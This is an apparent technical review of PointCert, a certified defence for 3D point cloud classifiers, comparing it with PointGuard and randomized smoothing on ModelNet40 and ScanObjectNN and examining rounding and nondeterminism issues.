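A program running PointCert will usually send all the sub-clouds to the processor as one array, padding them to the length of the longest and perhaps leaving out empty ones. An attacker who adds a point to the largest sub-cloud, or deletes the only point in another, can therefore change the shape of the array. That can change the last digits of the scores for all 400 sub-clouds, but the proof allows for only one altered vote.

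Few labels should flip, since a flip requires two nearly equal scores. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a language model whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with the batch size and the processors. However, that model used 16-bit numbers and produced long texts, in which an early difference affects everything that follows. A point cloud classifier makes one pass per sub-cloud and can use 32-bit numbers.

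The program can avoid the problem by always using an array of the same shape, with 400 places and room for, say, 64 points in each. It cuts larger groups to 64 points after sorting and ignores the labels of empty places. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding for the same purpose in language models. The program can instead use a routine that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, but this reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior*.

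Neither remedy covers a change of hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that different types of processor may use different routines. A certificate computed on one type therefore does not strictly apply to a vehicle that uses another.

A customer who can use f only through a provider's online service, a case Zhang and colleagues explicitly include, cannot control any of this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how a language model's output can depend on which other requests share its batch. If a provider ran f the same way, the customer could not verify that f always gave the same sub-cloud the same label.

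The certificate can also tolerate some numerical variation. Suppose u sub-clouds have top scores so close that rounding could reverse their order. Counting those votes as lost changes the condition for k altered sub-clouds from 2k ≤ G to 2(k + u) ≤ G. With the earlier gap of 169 and u = 4, the certified number of added points drops from 84 to 80. This approach requires a proven limit on the rounding error in f, which is harder to obtain than an array of fixed shape.

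### Rounding errors that broke other certificates

Many certificates for images give a radius within which no altered image receives a different label. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large. Just inside that radius, they found images with a different label for more than 50% of inputs to random linear classifiers and up to 15% of inputs to a neural network that reads handwritten digits. In those tests, they measured the size of the change with ordinary rounding. When they used a rigorous upper limit on that size instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a reliable fix, since some attacks still worked after a reduction of 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower limit through every step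 of the calculation.

PointCert cannot fail in this way. Its certificate comes from subtracting and dividing whole numbers, and its perturbation size is a count.

Rounding inside the network can also invalidate a certificate. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, which assumes that the network also computes without rounding. For normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii up to about two millionths in 32-bit arithmetic, but up to about 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. He then added a constant of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled its effect in the next layer. Accuracy changed only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, he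 found an image within the certified radius that the network labelled differently. The same manipulation of a network for small colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

In PointCert's proof, f is the function the program actually computes, including its rounding errors. The proof therefore doesn't assume exact arithmetic, and even large errors don't invalidate it if they are the same every time the program gets the same input.

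In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that pass verification but behave differently when the order or precision of the arithmetic changes. A dishonest provider might use this method to build an f whose labels depend on the shape of the array. One added point could then change all 400 votes, unless the customer runs f on arrays of a fixed shape.

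## Proofs that rely on random noise or random subsampling

Before PointCert, certificates for changed points came from two methods that use randomness. Randomized smoothing moves every point by a random amount, and PointGuard draws random subsets of the cloud. Each method has a proof that the label the classifier f gives most often on these randomized clouds does not change under small attacks. But a program can only estimate how often f gives each label, so the certificate has some probability of being wrong.

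### Gaussian noise on every point

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked with images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every input value, then classifies the noisy copy with f. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that f returns most often over all such copies.

If an attacker shifts the input, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new distributions overlap heavily as long as the shift is short compared with σ, so the winning label can lose only a limited share of the copies. Suppose f returns the top label with probability p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. The label then stays the same for any change whose ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is less than

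R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from p_A and p_B alone.

The same theorem applies to the 3n coordinates of a cloud of n points. It covers only modification attacks, because ℓp norms cannot represent additions or deletions.

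### Why the radius does not cover a single point

To convert this radius into a number of points, Liu and colleagues assume that no two permitted positions are more than η apart. An attacker who modifies t points then changes the cloud by at most η√t, so a certified radius γ covers up to ⌊γ²/η²⌋ modified points. For ModelNet40 they set η = 2√3, the diagonal of the cube that holds the objects. Covering one modified point therefore requires a radius of about 3.46, and covering 30 requires about 19.

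The program cannot certify these radii because the sample size limits what it can conclude about p_A. Even if all N noisy copies receive the same label, it can conclude only that p_A is at least α^(1/N), with error probability α. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

| σ | Noisy copies, N | α | Largest possible radius | Modified points certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.78 | 0 |
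| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 1.91 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues used σ = 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues used σ = 0.25. The last row has the sample size and α that Cohen and colleagues used for images. Certifying one point with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.0001 would take more than four trillion noisy copies, all with the same label. With 10,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 1.11, more than half the width of the cube, and noise of that size would leave little of the object to recognise.

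Liu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 0% for randomized smoothing at 30 modified points. The table shows that even a perfect base classifier f would score 0% there, so this result can't be due to noise making f less accurate, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the method's weak results. The score is 0% because ℓ2 radii convert badly into point counts, and it is little evidence of how the method performs against small movements, the attack it was designed for.

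The conversion also assumes that modified points stay inside the cube. If they could be placed anywhere, η would be unbounded and no radius would cover a change to even one point. PointCert's certificate does not require this assumption.

The same loss occurs with images. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how often the true label of an ImageNet photograph provably stays among a classifier's top three predictions when an attacker changes five pixels. The rate was 9.0% with a certificate converted from an ℓ2 radius and 69.2% with one that counts changed pixels directly.

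### How PointGuard counts subsets

PointGuard draws k of the cloud's n points at random without replacement and classifies this subset with f. The label probability p_i is the fraction of all possible k-point subsets that f labels i, and PointGuard outputs the label with the largest p_i. The probability gap D is the largest p_i minus the second largest.

Liu and colleagues derive PointGuard's certificate from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Here, the distributions are those of random subsets drawn from the original cloud and from the altered one. Some subsets can come only from the original cloud, some only from the altered cloud, and some from either. The classifier f gives the shared subsets the same label before and after the attack. The lemma identifies the worst possible f, which assigns the winning label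 to every subset found only in the original cloud and the rival label to every subset found only in the altered one.

Simple counting leads to the same conditions. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. A random subset contains at least one of r given points with probability

q(r) = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

If an attacker modifies r points, the top label can lose up to a share q(r) of the subsets, and the runner-up can gain as much. The predicted label therefore cannot change if 2q(r) < D, where D is the gap between the two labels' original shares.

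If the attacker deletes r points, the subsets that contained them disappear and no new ones replace them. The winning class can lose a share q(r), but the rival class gains nothing, so the condition is q(r) < D.

If the attacker adds r points, the original subsets and their votes stay the same, but the new subsets may all vote for the rival. The label is safe if C(n + r, k) / C(n, k) − 1 < D.

For mixtures of added, deleted and modified points, Liu and colleagues take the worst case over every size the altered cloud could have. Their formula is always largest when the size stays the same, so a mixture has the same certificate as modifications alone. They also prove that these certificates are tight if nothing is known about f beyond the label probabilities.

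### A cloud of 2,048 points

Suppose n = 2,048 and k = 16, as in Liu and colleagues' main experiments, and D is exactly 0.8. Then 2q(r) must stay below 0.8 for modifications, and the left side of the condition above must stay below 0.8 for additions and deletions.

| Attack | Certified points | Value at that number | Value with one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | 64 | 0.7989 | 0.8086 |
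| Addition | 76 | 0.7952 | 0.8088 |
| Deletion | 195 | 0.7995 | 0.8013 |

PointGuard certifies against about three times as many deleted points as modified points. In PointCert the ratio is two, because deleting a point there can still switch a vote to the rival class, whereas in PointGuard it can only remove votes.

Liu and colleagues trained PointNet on random subsets of ModelNet40 clouds and certified 69.7% of the test clouds at 30 modified points. They also compared PointGuard under deletions with the measured accuracy of DUP-Net, the outlier-removal defence, under one deletion attack. To help interpret these results, the second column below gives values computed from the conditions above.

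| Attack | Gap required | PointGuard, certified accuracy | DUP-Net, empirical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deletions | 0.33 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 30 modifications | 0.42 | 69.7% | – |
| 100 deletions | 0.55 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 deletions | 0.71 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

Certified accuracy falls steadily as the required gap grows, for every attack in the table. In more than half of the test clouds, the correct label led by over 70 percentage points, even though f received only 16 points at a time. PointGuard's certified accuracy against every deletion attack of a given size is within about four percentage points of the accuracy DUP-Net achieved against a single attack.

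Training PointNet on whole clouds substantially lowered certified accuracy, because a subset of 16 points looks very different from a whole cloud.

### How the subset size limits the certificate

A larger k makes each subset easier to classify, but also more likely to contain a changed point. Zhang and colleagues ran PointGuard on clouds of 10,000 points with k = 256, so each point belongs to 2.56% of all subsets. Suppose f is perfect, so that D = 1. Modifying 26 points affects 49.1% of the subsets, and the winner keeps its majority. Modifying 27 affects 50.4%, and the rival could win. PointGuard therefore cannot certify more than 26 modified points in this setting, however good f is, so its certified accuracy at 50 modified points had to be 0. The limit for additions is also 26.

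Deletions have no comparable limit in theory. A perfect f would keep its label through 9,744 deletions, which would leave 256 points. In practice, a program has to estimate D from a sample of subsets, and with 10,000 subsets the limit drops to 227 deletions.

With smaller subsets the limits are much higher:

| Method | Points in the cloud | Points per subset | Modifications, at most | Additions, at most |
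|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 16 | 86 | 90 |
| PointGuard | 10,000 | 256 | 26 | 26 |
| PointGuard | 10,000 | 25 | 273 | 280 |
| PointCert, 400 groups | 10,000 | about 25 | 100 | 200 |

In the last two rows, PointGuard surprisingly has higher limits than PointCert at the same subset size. Modifying a point affects 1 in 400 subsets in PointGuard, because the new version replaces the old one in every subset that contained it. In PointCert, it affects 2 in 400 groups, because the old version leaves one group and the new version enters another.

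The advantage remains for imperfect classifiers. In the earlier PointCert example, the winner had 65% of the votes and the rival 22.5%, so PointCert certified 42 modifications. With the same shares and k = 25, PointGuard's formula gives 94, or about 84 if the shares are estimated from 10,000 subsets.

The shares should also be similar in practice. If MD5 behaves like a random assignment, each of PointCert's groups is a random subset of about 25 points, so the same f would label PointCert's groups and PointGuard's subsets about equally well.

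Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not fit this neatly. They tried PointGuard with k = 32, 64, 128 and 256. When k was very small, it tolerated more changed points but was much less accurate than PointCert without an attack. They attribute the lower accuracy to estimating the label probabilities. Estimation error seems too small to explain it, because with 10,000 subsets the winning label is in doubt only when its lead is below about five percentage points. Liu and colleagues, using k = 16 on smaller clouds, found accuracy without an attack only slightly below that of an undefended PointNet. How each study trained f may explain part of the difference, but the published results do not settle this. The choice of k = 256 strongly affects how PointGuard compares with PointCert.

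### Randomized ablation

PointGuard's condition for modifications comes from earlier work on images. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep k randomly chosen pixels of an image and replace the rest with a marker that means "no information". If the attacker changed none of the k kept pixels, f receives the same input and gives the same label. Each label's probability can therefore change by at most q(r), the chance of keeping at least one changed pixel.

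On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they kept 45 pixels per image and classified about 97% of the test images correctly. They certified more than half of the images against any change to 8 pixels.

Jia and colleagues extended the method to a classifier's top few labels. For a single label, their condition has the same form as PointGuard's for modifications. Each label probability is a whole number of subsets divided by C(n, k), so they also rounded the estimates in the defender's favour. The gain is negligible here, because 2,048 points have about 4 × 10³⁹ subsets of 16.

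Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to point clouds by keeping a random selection of points and setting the others to a special value. The adapted method's certified accuracy was similar to PointGuard's and lower than PointCert's. The similarity to PointGuard follows from the formulas if both methods keep the same number of points. The adapted method covers only modifications, because the replaced points stay in the cloud and its size cannot change.

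### Estimating the probability gap

There are too many subsets (4 × 10³⁹) to label them all with f, so Liu and colleagues draw N = 10,000 of them and count the labels. They then apply the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives limits on a probability from the number of times an event occurred. The lower limit for the winner is the smallest probability compatible with its count, and the upper limit for the rival is the largest probability compatible with the rival's count. To keep the probability that any of the limits on the 40 labels fails to at most α = 0.0001, they allow each to fail with probability at most 0.0001/40.

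Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 subsets vote for the winner and 1,000 for one rival. The observed gap is 0.8, but the limits are about 0.886 for the winner and 0.114 for the rival, so the certificate can use a gap of only 0.771. For n = 2,048 and k = 16, this lowers the certified number of modified points from 64 to 61.

If the winner's lower limit does not exceed the rival's upper limit, PointGuard abstains and outputs no label.

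### What the error probability means

For one cloud, α caps the chance that the program will draw subsets misleading enough to make the limits wrong, here at 0.0001. This probability applies before the draw, since afterwards the certificate is either right or wrong. A misleading draw can still produce a correct certificate, because f may be more robust than the worst case that the proof allows for. Zhang and colleagues' figure of one incorrect guarantee per 1,000 classifications at α = 0.001 is therefore better read as an upper limit.

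The chance of at least one wrong certificate grows with the number of clouds tested. ModelNet40 has 2,468 test clouds, so at α = 0.0001 the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.25, and the chance of at least one is at most 22% if the draws are independent. One wrong certificate in 2,468 hardly changes the reported certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues call such figures "approximate" certified accuracy because some certificates may be wrong, and they found the difference from the exact figure negligible for small α.

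A system that classifies clouds continuously can use a much smaller α. In the example with 9,000 votes, lowering α from 0.0001 to one in a trillion reduces the certificate only from 61 points to 59. A system classifying ten clouds a second would then be expected to issue at most one wrong certificate in 3,000 years. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument against probabilistic guarantees, at least the part based on how often they fail.

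Reducing α does not remove another weakness. As Levine and Feizi point out for their own method, the guarantee applies to the ideal classifier, which knows the exact label probabilities, but the program that classifies the attacked cloud has to estimate them again.

If the attacker modifies all 64 certified points in the case with an exact gap of 0.8, the winner's lead could shrink to 0.11 percentage points, or about 11 votes in 10,000. The difference between the two sampled counts has a standard deviation of about 100 votes, so in this worst case a plain majority of the sample would choose the wrong label about 45% of the time.

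PointGuard's rule for abstaining prevents nearly all of these errors, but the attacked cloud then usually gets no label. Cohen and colleagues describe the same problem for randomized smoothing, where an attacker just inside the certified radius can force the program to abstain often. They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead. PointCert's guarantee covers the label the program outputs, because it counts all 400 votes both times.

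### Fixing the random seed

Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes PointGuard deterministic, because the program then draws the same N subsets each time it runs on the same cloud. The votes are exact counts, so PointCert's argument applies with N votes in place of 400, but the certificate now depends on how many of those N subsets one changed point can affect.

In the worst case, an added point enters all N subsamples, so the impact factor is N. The vote gap is at most N, so the certificate covers at most ⌊N/(2N)⌋ = 0 added points. This explains the low certified accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured for the fixed-seed version.

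The probabilistic version avoids this because its proof concerns all possible subsets. With k = 256 and 10,000 points, an added point belongs to only about 2.56% of them. A draw could include it in most of the N subsets, but this is so unlikely that the error probability accounts for it. This reasoning holds only if the draw is independent of the cloud. An attacker who knows a fixed seed can look for a cloud on which the resulting subsets give a misleading estimate, so publishing the seed would undermine the probabilistic guarantee too.

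A program could instead use a hash function to decide, for each point and each subset, whether the point belongs to that subset. A new point would then not affect which subsets the other points belong to. If the hash behaved like a random assignment, it would be very unlikely that any of the 2⁹⁶ possible positions entered more than 500 of 10,000 subsets. An impact factor of 500 would allow certificates of up to 10 additions. But a deterministic guarantee would need a proof that the actual hash function keeps every position within that limit. PointCert needs no such proof because its groups do not overlap.

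## Certified accuracy on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN

PointCert's formula computes a certificate from the votes, which depend on how often f recognises an object from about 25 of its points. This can only be measured by experiment, and Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on two public benchmarks, ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN.

### Designed objects and scanned objects

ModelNet40 consists of computer-designed models of aeroplanes, chairs, tables and other objects, with points sampled evenly from their surfaces. ScanObjectNN comes from scans of real rooms. Uy, Pham and colleagues (*Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, 2019) picked its 2,902 objects from 700 indoor scenes and checked each one by hand.

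| | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Computer-designed models | Scans of indoor scenes |
| Classes | 40 | 15 |
| Training clouds | 9,843 | 2,319 |
| Test clouds | 2,468 | 583 |
| Average points per cloud | 10,000 | 9,594 without background, 9,774 with background |

Zhang and colleagues used two versions of ScanObjectNN. One keeps only the object's own points, while the other keeps every point inside a box around the object, which may include some floor, wall or nearby furniture. They limited each cloud to 10,000 points, so background points can replace some of the object's points.

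The designed objects in ModelNet40 are complete and free of noise. The scans in ScanObjectNN have uneven density, wavy surfaces and holes where something blocked the camera. Beds, cabinets and desks usually stand against a wall, so no scan shows them whole. Uy and colleagues trained and tested an undefended PointNet on each data set, and it correctly classified 89.2% of ModelNet40, 79.2% of ScanObjectNN without background and 73.3% with background. Good results on designed objects are weak evidence of good results on scanned ones, because a PointNet trained on ModelNet40 recognised only 42.3% of the scanned objects, even without background and with only the 11 classes that the two data sets share.

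Scans are also harder for PointCert in particular. Each sub-cloud is a random sample of the same scan, so if the back of a desk is missing from the scan, it is missing from all 400 sub-clouds. If f then misclassifies the desk as a table, it will probably do so in many sub-clouds, which narrows the vote gap more than scattered mistakes would.

Classifiers also seem to tolerate less disturbance on scanned objects. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, measured how much a network's internal description of an object changes when random noise increases from slight to strong. For PointNet, the similarity fell by 0.143 on ModelNet40 and by 0.485 on ScanObjectNN. It also fell more on ScanObjectNN for the other nine networks they tested. They trained on 450 ModelNet40 objects but only 200 from ScanObjectNN, which may explain part of the difference.

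ScanObjectNN is still easier than many real settings. Uy and colleagues discarded objects that were ambiguous, badly reconstructed or too sparse, and PointCert should have most trouble with sparse clouds. They also made harder versions by shifting, rotating and rescaling the bounding box used to cut out each object. PointNet was 68.2% accurate on the hardest version, which Zhang and colleagues did not use. All of ScanObjectNN's scans come from indoor depth cameras, so neither benchmark includes LiDAR scans like those a self-driving car would classify.

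### How the experiment worked

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier f on half of the training clouds, about 4,900 for ModelNet40 and about 1,160 for ScanObjectNN (77 per class on average). They reserved the other half for a customer who wants to train a network that fills in missing points. The main result does not use that network, so a developer who trained f on all the clouds might get better results.

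The main experiments used PointNet as f, trained on sub-clouds, with MD5 and m = 400. Classifying a cloud took less than 0.51 seconds. The 400 votes take little time because each of the 10,000 points goes through the network only once, as part of its own group. PointGuard, with 10,000 subsets of 256 points, processes 2.56 million points per cloud, and randomized smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies processes 100 million.

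### 79% at 50 changed points

On ModelNet40, PointCert's certified accuracy was 79%, or about 1,950 of the 2,468 test clouds, against an attacker who may add, delete or modify up to 50 points in any combination. For each of these clouds, the correct label received at least 200 more of the 400 votes than any other label. The same margin certifies 100 additions or 100 deletions, so certified accuracy is also 79% for those attacks. The undefended PointNet in Uy and colleagues' test reached 89.2% with no attack, though with different training data.

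Certified accuracy must drop sharply before the limit of 100 modified points, however good f is, because certifying 99 modifications requires a vote gap of at least 396. Three votes for the same rival class always bring the gap below that.

Fifty points are 0.5% of a 10,000-point cloud. On a desk with 4 square metres of evenly sampled surface, 50 points cover about 200 square centimetres, roughly the front of a paperback. The points an attacker changes don't have to be next to each other, though, and the attacker can put the new ones anywhere.

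The 79% figure comes from 2,468 test clouds, and the choice of test objects alone makes it uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way as an estimate for other objects of the same kind. This uncertainty does not affect the certificates, which are exact.

### What the ScanObjectNN results cover

Zhang and colleagues published their ScanObjectNN results only as curves in the supplement. The curves compare ways of training f, numbers of groups and amounts of labelled data, but none includes PointGuard or randomized smoothing. Zhang and colleagues say they also compared PointCert with existing defences on ScanObjectNN, but the published evidence that it beats them comes from ModelNet40.

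With 400 groups, the formula gives the same limits for ScanObjectNN as for ModelNet40, and the average sub-cloud is almost as large, with 24 points. No ScanObjectNN cloud has more than 10,000 points and the average without background is 9,594, so at most 8% of the clouds can have fewer than 5,000. Very small sub-clouds are therefore unlikely to explain a large difference between the two benchmarks.

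With 583 test clouds, a certified accuracy of 60% would be uncertain by about four percentage points either way. Results for rare classes would be much less certain. For example, the whole data set has 78 bags, and the test set holds about a fifth of all objects, so it probably has about 16 bags.

The ScanObjectNN points may also have included colours. Zhang and colleagues give √15 as the largest distance between two points when they convert randomized smoothing's radius. This would be the largest distance if the points lay in a cube with sides of length 2 and each had three colour values between 0 and 1. However, Liu and colleagues used the same number for another data set, ScanNet, whose points have six values, so Zhang and colleagues may have reused it. If the ScanObjectNN points had colours, PointNet's accuracies of 79.2% and 73.3% would be a poor reference, since Uy and colleagues used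 only coordinates.

### Results on smaller clouds

Liu and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 69.7% for PointGuard at 30 modified points, using clouds of 2,048 points. PointCert reached 79% at 50 modified points, but with clouds of 10,000 points. Thirty points are 1.46% of a 2,048-point cloud. The same share of a 10,000-point cloud would be 146 points, which is more than PointCert with 400 groups can certify for any cloud.

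PointCert would do much worse on the smaller clouds if its sub-clouds stayed the same size. With 25 points per sub-cloud, there would be only 82 sub-clouds, which could certify at most 20 modifications. With 16 points per sub-cloud, the subset size Liu and colleagues used, there would be 128 sub-clouds, and certifying 30 modifications would take a vote gap of at least 120, or 94% of all votes. PointGuard needs a lead of only 42% in that setting.

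Zhang and colleagues say that PointCert still outperforms earlier defences on sub-sampled clouds, but they give no figures. If PointCert kept 400 groups, a lead of 30% of the votes would be enough to certify a prediction against 30 modified points, but the base classifier would have to recognise objects from about five points. The claim may be true for the settings they chose, but they don't report those settings, so it is hard to interpret.

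Whether the number or the percentage of changed points matters more depends on the attacker. The number is the better measure if the attacker can inject 50 false points, because those points have less influence on a denser cloud. If the attacker instead covers part of an object, the percentage is better, because a denser scan has more points in the covered part.

### How fair the comparison was

On ModelNet40, with 50 arbitrarily changed points, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79%, while PointGuard and randomized smoothing both had 0. All three methods can give up some ordinary accuracy for more robustness. To compare them fairly, Zhang and colleagues followed Liu and colleagues in tuning PointGuard and randomized smoothing until their certified accuracy without an attack was similar to PointCert's. The resulting settings were σ = 0.25 for randomized smoothing and k = 256 for PointGuard.

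Matching accuracy is a reasonable way to choose settings, but with these settings PointGuard can certify at most 26 modified points and randomized smoothing can certify none. Both methods would therefore have zero certified accuracy at 50 points, however well they classified the clouds.

The table shows the lead each method needs on a 10,000-point cloud, as a percentage of all votes. The PointGuard values come from Liu and colleagues' formula with exact vote shares. Estimating the shares from a sample raises the required lead slightly.

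| Method | Lead needed for 10 modified points | Lead needed for 50 modified points | Modified points, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCert, 400 groups | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| PointGuard, k = 32 | 6% | 30% | 213 |
| PointGuard, k = 64 | 12% | 55% | 107 |
| PointGuard, k = 128 | 24% | 95% | 53 |
| PointGuard, k = 256 | 46% | Impossible | 26 |

Zhang and colleagues also ran PointGuard with k = 32, 64 and 128, but published the results only as curves. As the table suggests, PointGuard tolerated more changed points when the subsets were very small. Its low accuracy without an attack in those runs must come from f's votes, because at k = 32 the certificate itself allows more changed points than PointCert's.

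Liu and colleagues' own results suggest that PointGuard can do much better with small subsets. They used k = 16 on ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points. Sixteen random points from such a cloud should look much like 16 random points from a 10,000-point cloud of the same object, since both are even samples of the same surface. The vote shares should then be about the same, but each changed point affects fewer subsets of the larger cloud. This makes it possible to convert the published results:

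| PointGuard's certified accuracy, k = 16 | Measured on 2,048 points at | Same lead on 10,000 points certifies |
|---|---|---|
| 73.4% | 50 deletions | 111 modifications |
| 69.7% | 30 modifications | 146 modifications |
| 64.3% | 100 deletions | 199 modifications |
| 53.5% | 150 deletions | 267 modifications |

By this estimate, PointGuard with k = 16 would certify at least 73.4% of the clouds at 50 modified points, compared with PointCert's 79%. It would also certify many clouds beyond 100 modifications, where PointCert cannot certify any. No experiment has confirmed this estimate. Liu and colleagues also used the full training set of 9,843 clouds, twice as many as Zhang and colleagues used for f. Even so, the estimate suggests that the real difference between the methods is far smaller than 79% versus 0%.

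### Why 25 points did as well as 256

Surprisingly, PointGuard needed subsets of 256 points to match the accuracy PointCert got from sub-clouds of about 25. Sub-clouds that small are enough for PointCert because the correct label can still win the vote despite many scattered mistakes. PointGuard also uses a vote, with 10,000 votes instead of 400, so small subsets should have worked for it too.

A difference in training could explain this. PointCert splits each training cloud into 400 sub-clouds and trains f on all of them, so one pass through half of ModelNet40 provides almost two million examples. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, each pass uses one random subset per cloud, or about 4,900 examples for the same data. If Zhang and colleagues trained PointGuard this way for the same number of passes, its base classifier was trained on 1/400 as many examples. That would probably do the most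 harm when k is small, because small subsets of one object differ so much from each other. The paper does not report how many passes each classifier was trained for, so this is only a conjecture.

Someone could settle the question by running PointGuard with k = 25 on the same clouds, using the f that Zhang and colleagues trained for PointCert. This would need 25 times as many classifications as PointCert, or about 13 seconds per cloud at the reported speed, and less than nine hours for the whole ModelNet40 test set.

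PointGuard would probably do at least as well as PointCert in this test. Every cloud that PointCert certifies at 50 modifications has a lead of at least 50% among its 400 groups. Random subsets of about the same size should give a similar lead, and PointGuard needs only about 24% at k = 25, plus a few percentage points to allow for estimation error. It should therefore certify nearly all of the same clouds and some others. However, PointCert's certificates are never wrong, and it needs only 400 classifications per cloud instead of PointGuard's 10,000.

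### Independent checks and later results

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a reproduction of PointCert's results. Three of PointCert's four authors also wrote the PointGuard paper, so nobody outside that group has checked the comparison between the two methods either. There also seems to be no later certificate for added, deleted and modified points on these two benchmarks. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) mentions only PointGuard when it reviews certified defences for 3D classification.

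Later papers report certified accuracy on the same datasets, but against small movements of many points. Zhou and colleagues used ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points and clouds of 2,048 points from the hardest version of ScanObjectNN. They compared their method with randomized smoothing, an undefended classifier and two defences without robustness guarantees, including DUP-Net. They discuss PointCert but did not test it.

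*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) applies randomized smoothing to ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points. It reports the spread of results across five training runs with different random seeds. Zhang and colleagues report no spread, so it is unclear how much their 79% would vary if f were retrained.

Some published percentages measure something different from PointCert's. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of 74.03% for a PointNet that classifies clouds of only 16 points. The guarantee allows every coordinate to move by up to 0.005, and the test used 100 ModelNet40 objects. Since 57/77 is 74.03%, the percentage probably covers only the 77 objects that the network classified correctly before any perturbation, in which case the certified accuracy over all 100 objects would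 be 57%.

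## What raises or lowers certified accuracy

A developer who uses PointCert has to choose the number of groups, a hash function and a base classifier f, and prepare f for sub-clouds of about 25 points. Zhang and colleagues varied these choices one at a time and published the results as curves, so the direction of each effect is clear but its exact size usually isn't.

### The number of groups

Zhang and colleagues tested 200, 400, 600 and 800 groups (m). With fewer groups, accuracy without an attack was higher, but certified accuracy fell to 0 at a smaller number of changed points. In a cloud of 10,000 points, the average sub-cloud has 50 points when m = 200, 25 when m = 400 and 12.5 when m = 800. With a larger m, f has fewer points from which to classify each sub-cloud, but each changed point affects a smaller share of the votes.

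The table shows both effects for three hypothetical point clouds. The percentages are assumed vote shares for the correct label and its strongest rival, which has the smaller index. The certificates are for added points.

| Cloud | m = 200 | m = 400 | m = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% to 1%, certifies 96 | 95% to 2%, certifies 185 | 88% to 5%, certifies 331 |
| Average | 75% to 15%, certifies 59 | 65% to 22.5%, certifies 84 | 50% to 30%, certifies 79 |
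| Hard | 48% to 40%, certifies 7 | 42% to 43%, wrong label | 35% to 45%, wrong label |

Doubling m raises a certificate only if the winning label's percentage lead falls by less than half. For the average cloud, two doublings cut the lead from 60% to 42.5% and then to 20%, so the certificate rises and then drops. The easy cloud's certificate rises with each doubling, while the hard cloud becomes misclassified. Averaged over a test set, these effects produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found, in which certified accuracy is higher with a small m when there is no attack and with a large m when the attack is big.

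The best number of groups, m, depends on the attack the developer expects. Certifying 50 modifications requires a lead of about 50% of the votes when m = 400, but only 25% when m = 800. When m = 200, it requires all 200 votes and is possible only for the label that comes first in the numbering. The headline result of 79% certified accuracy at 50 changed points would therefore be impossible with 200 groups, however good the classifier f was.

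Choosing m separately for each cloud to get the largest certificate makes the certificate invalid. A certificate for m = 400 proves only that the vote among 400 groups keeps the same winner. After an attack, m = 800 might give a larger certificate, and the program would then output the winner of that vote, which could be a different label.

### Training f on sub-clouds

Zhang and colleagues describe three scenarios in which a model provider trains f and a customer uses it. In Scenario I, the provider trains f on whole clouds in the usual way, and the customer applies it directly to sub-clouds. In Scenario II, the provider splits every training cloud into m sub-clouds, gives each the label of the whole cloud and trains f on those. In Scenario III, the provider trains f on whole clouds, but the customer first passes each sub-cloud through a second network that fills in missing points.

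Certified accuracy was highest in Scenario II, followed by III and then I. Scenario I did worst because the classifier f was not trained on clouds as sparse as the sub-clouds. Ben Jmaa and Chaieb (2026) measured the effect of sparsity in *Low-Density 3D Point Cloud Classification* by training four networks on ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points and testing them on random samples of 64 points, more than twice as many as PointCert's sub-clouds usually contain.

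| Network | Accuracy on 1,024 points | Accuracy on 64 points |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 92.42% | 35.45% |
| Point-TnT | 92.79% | 38.17% |
| DGCNN | 93.27% | 4.62% |
| PointMLP | 94.08% | 4.29% |

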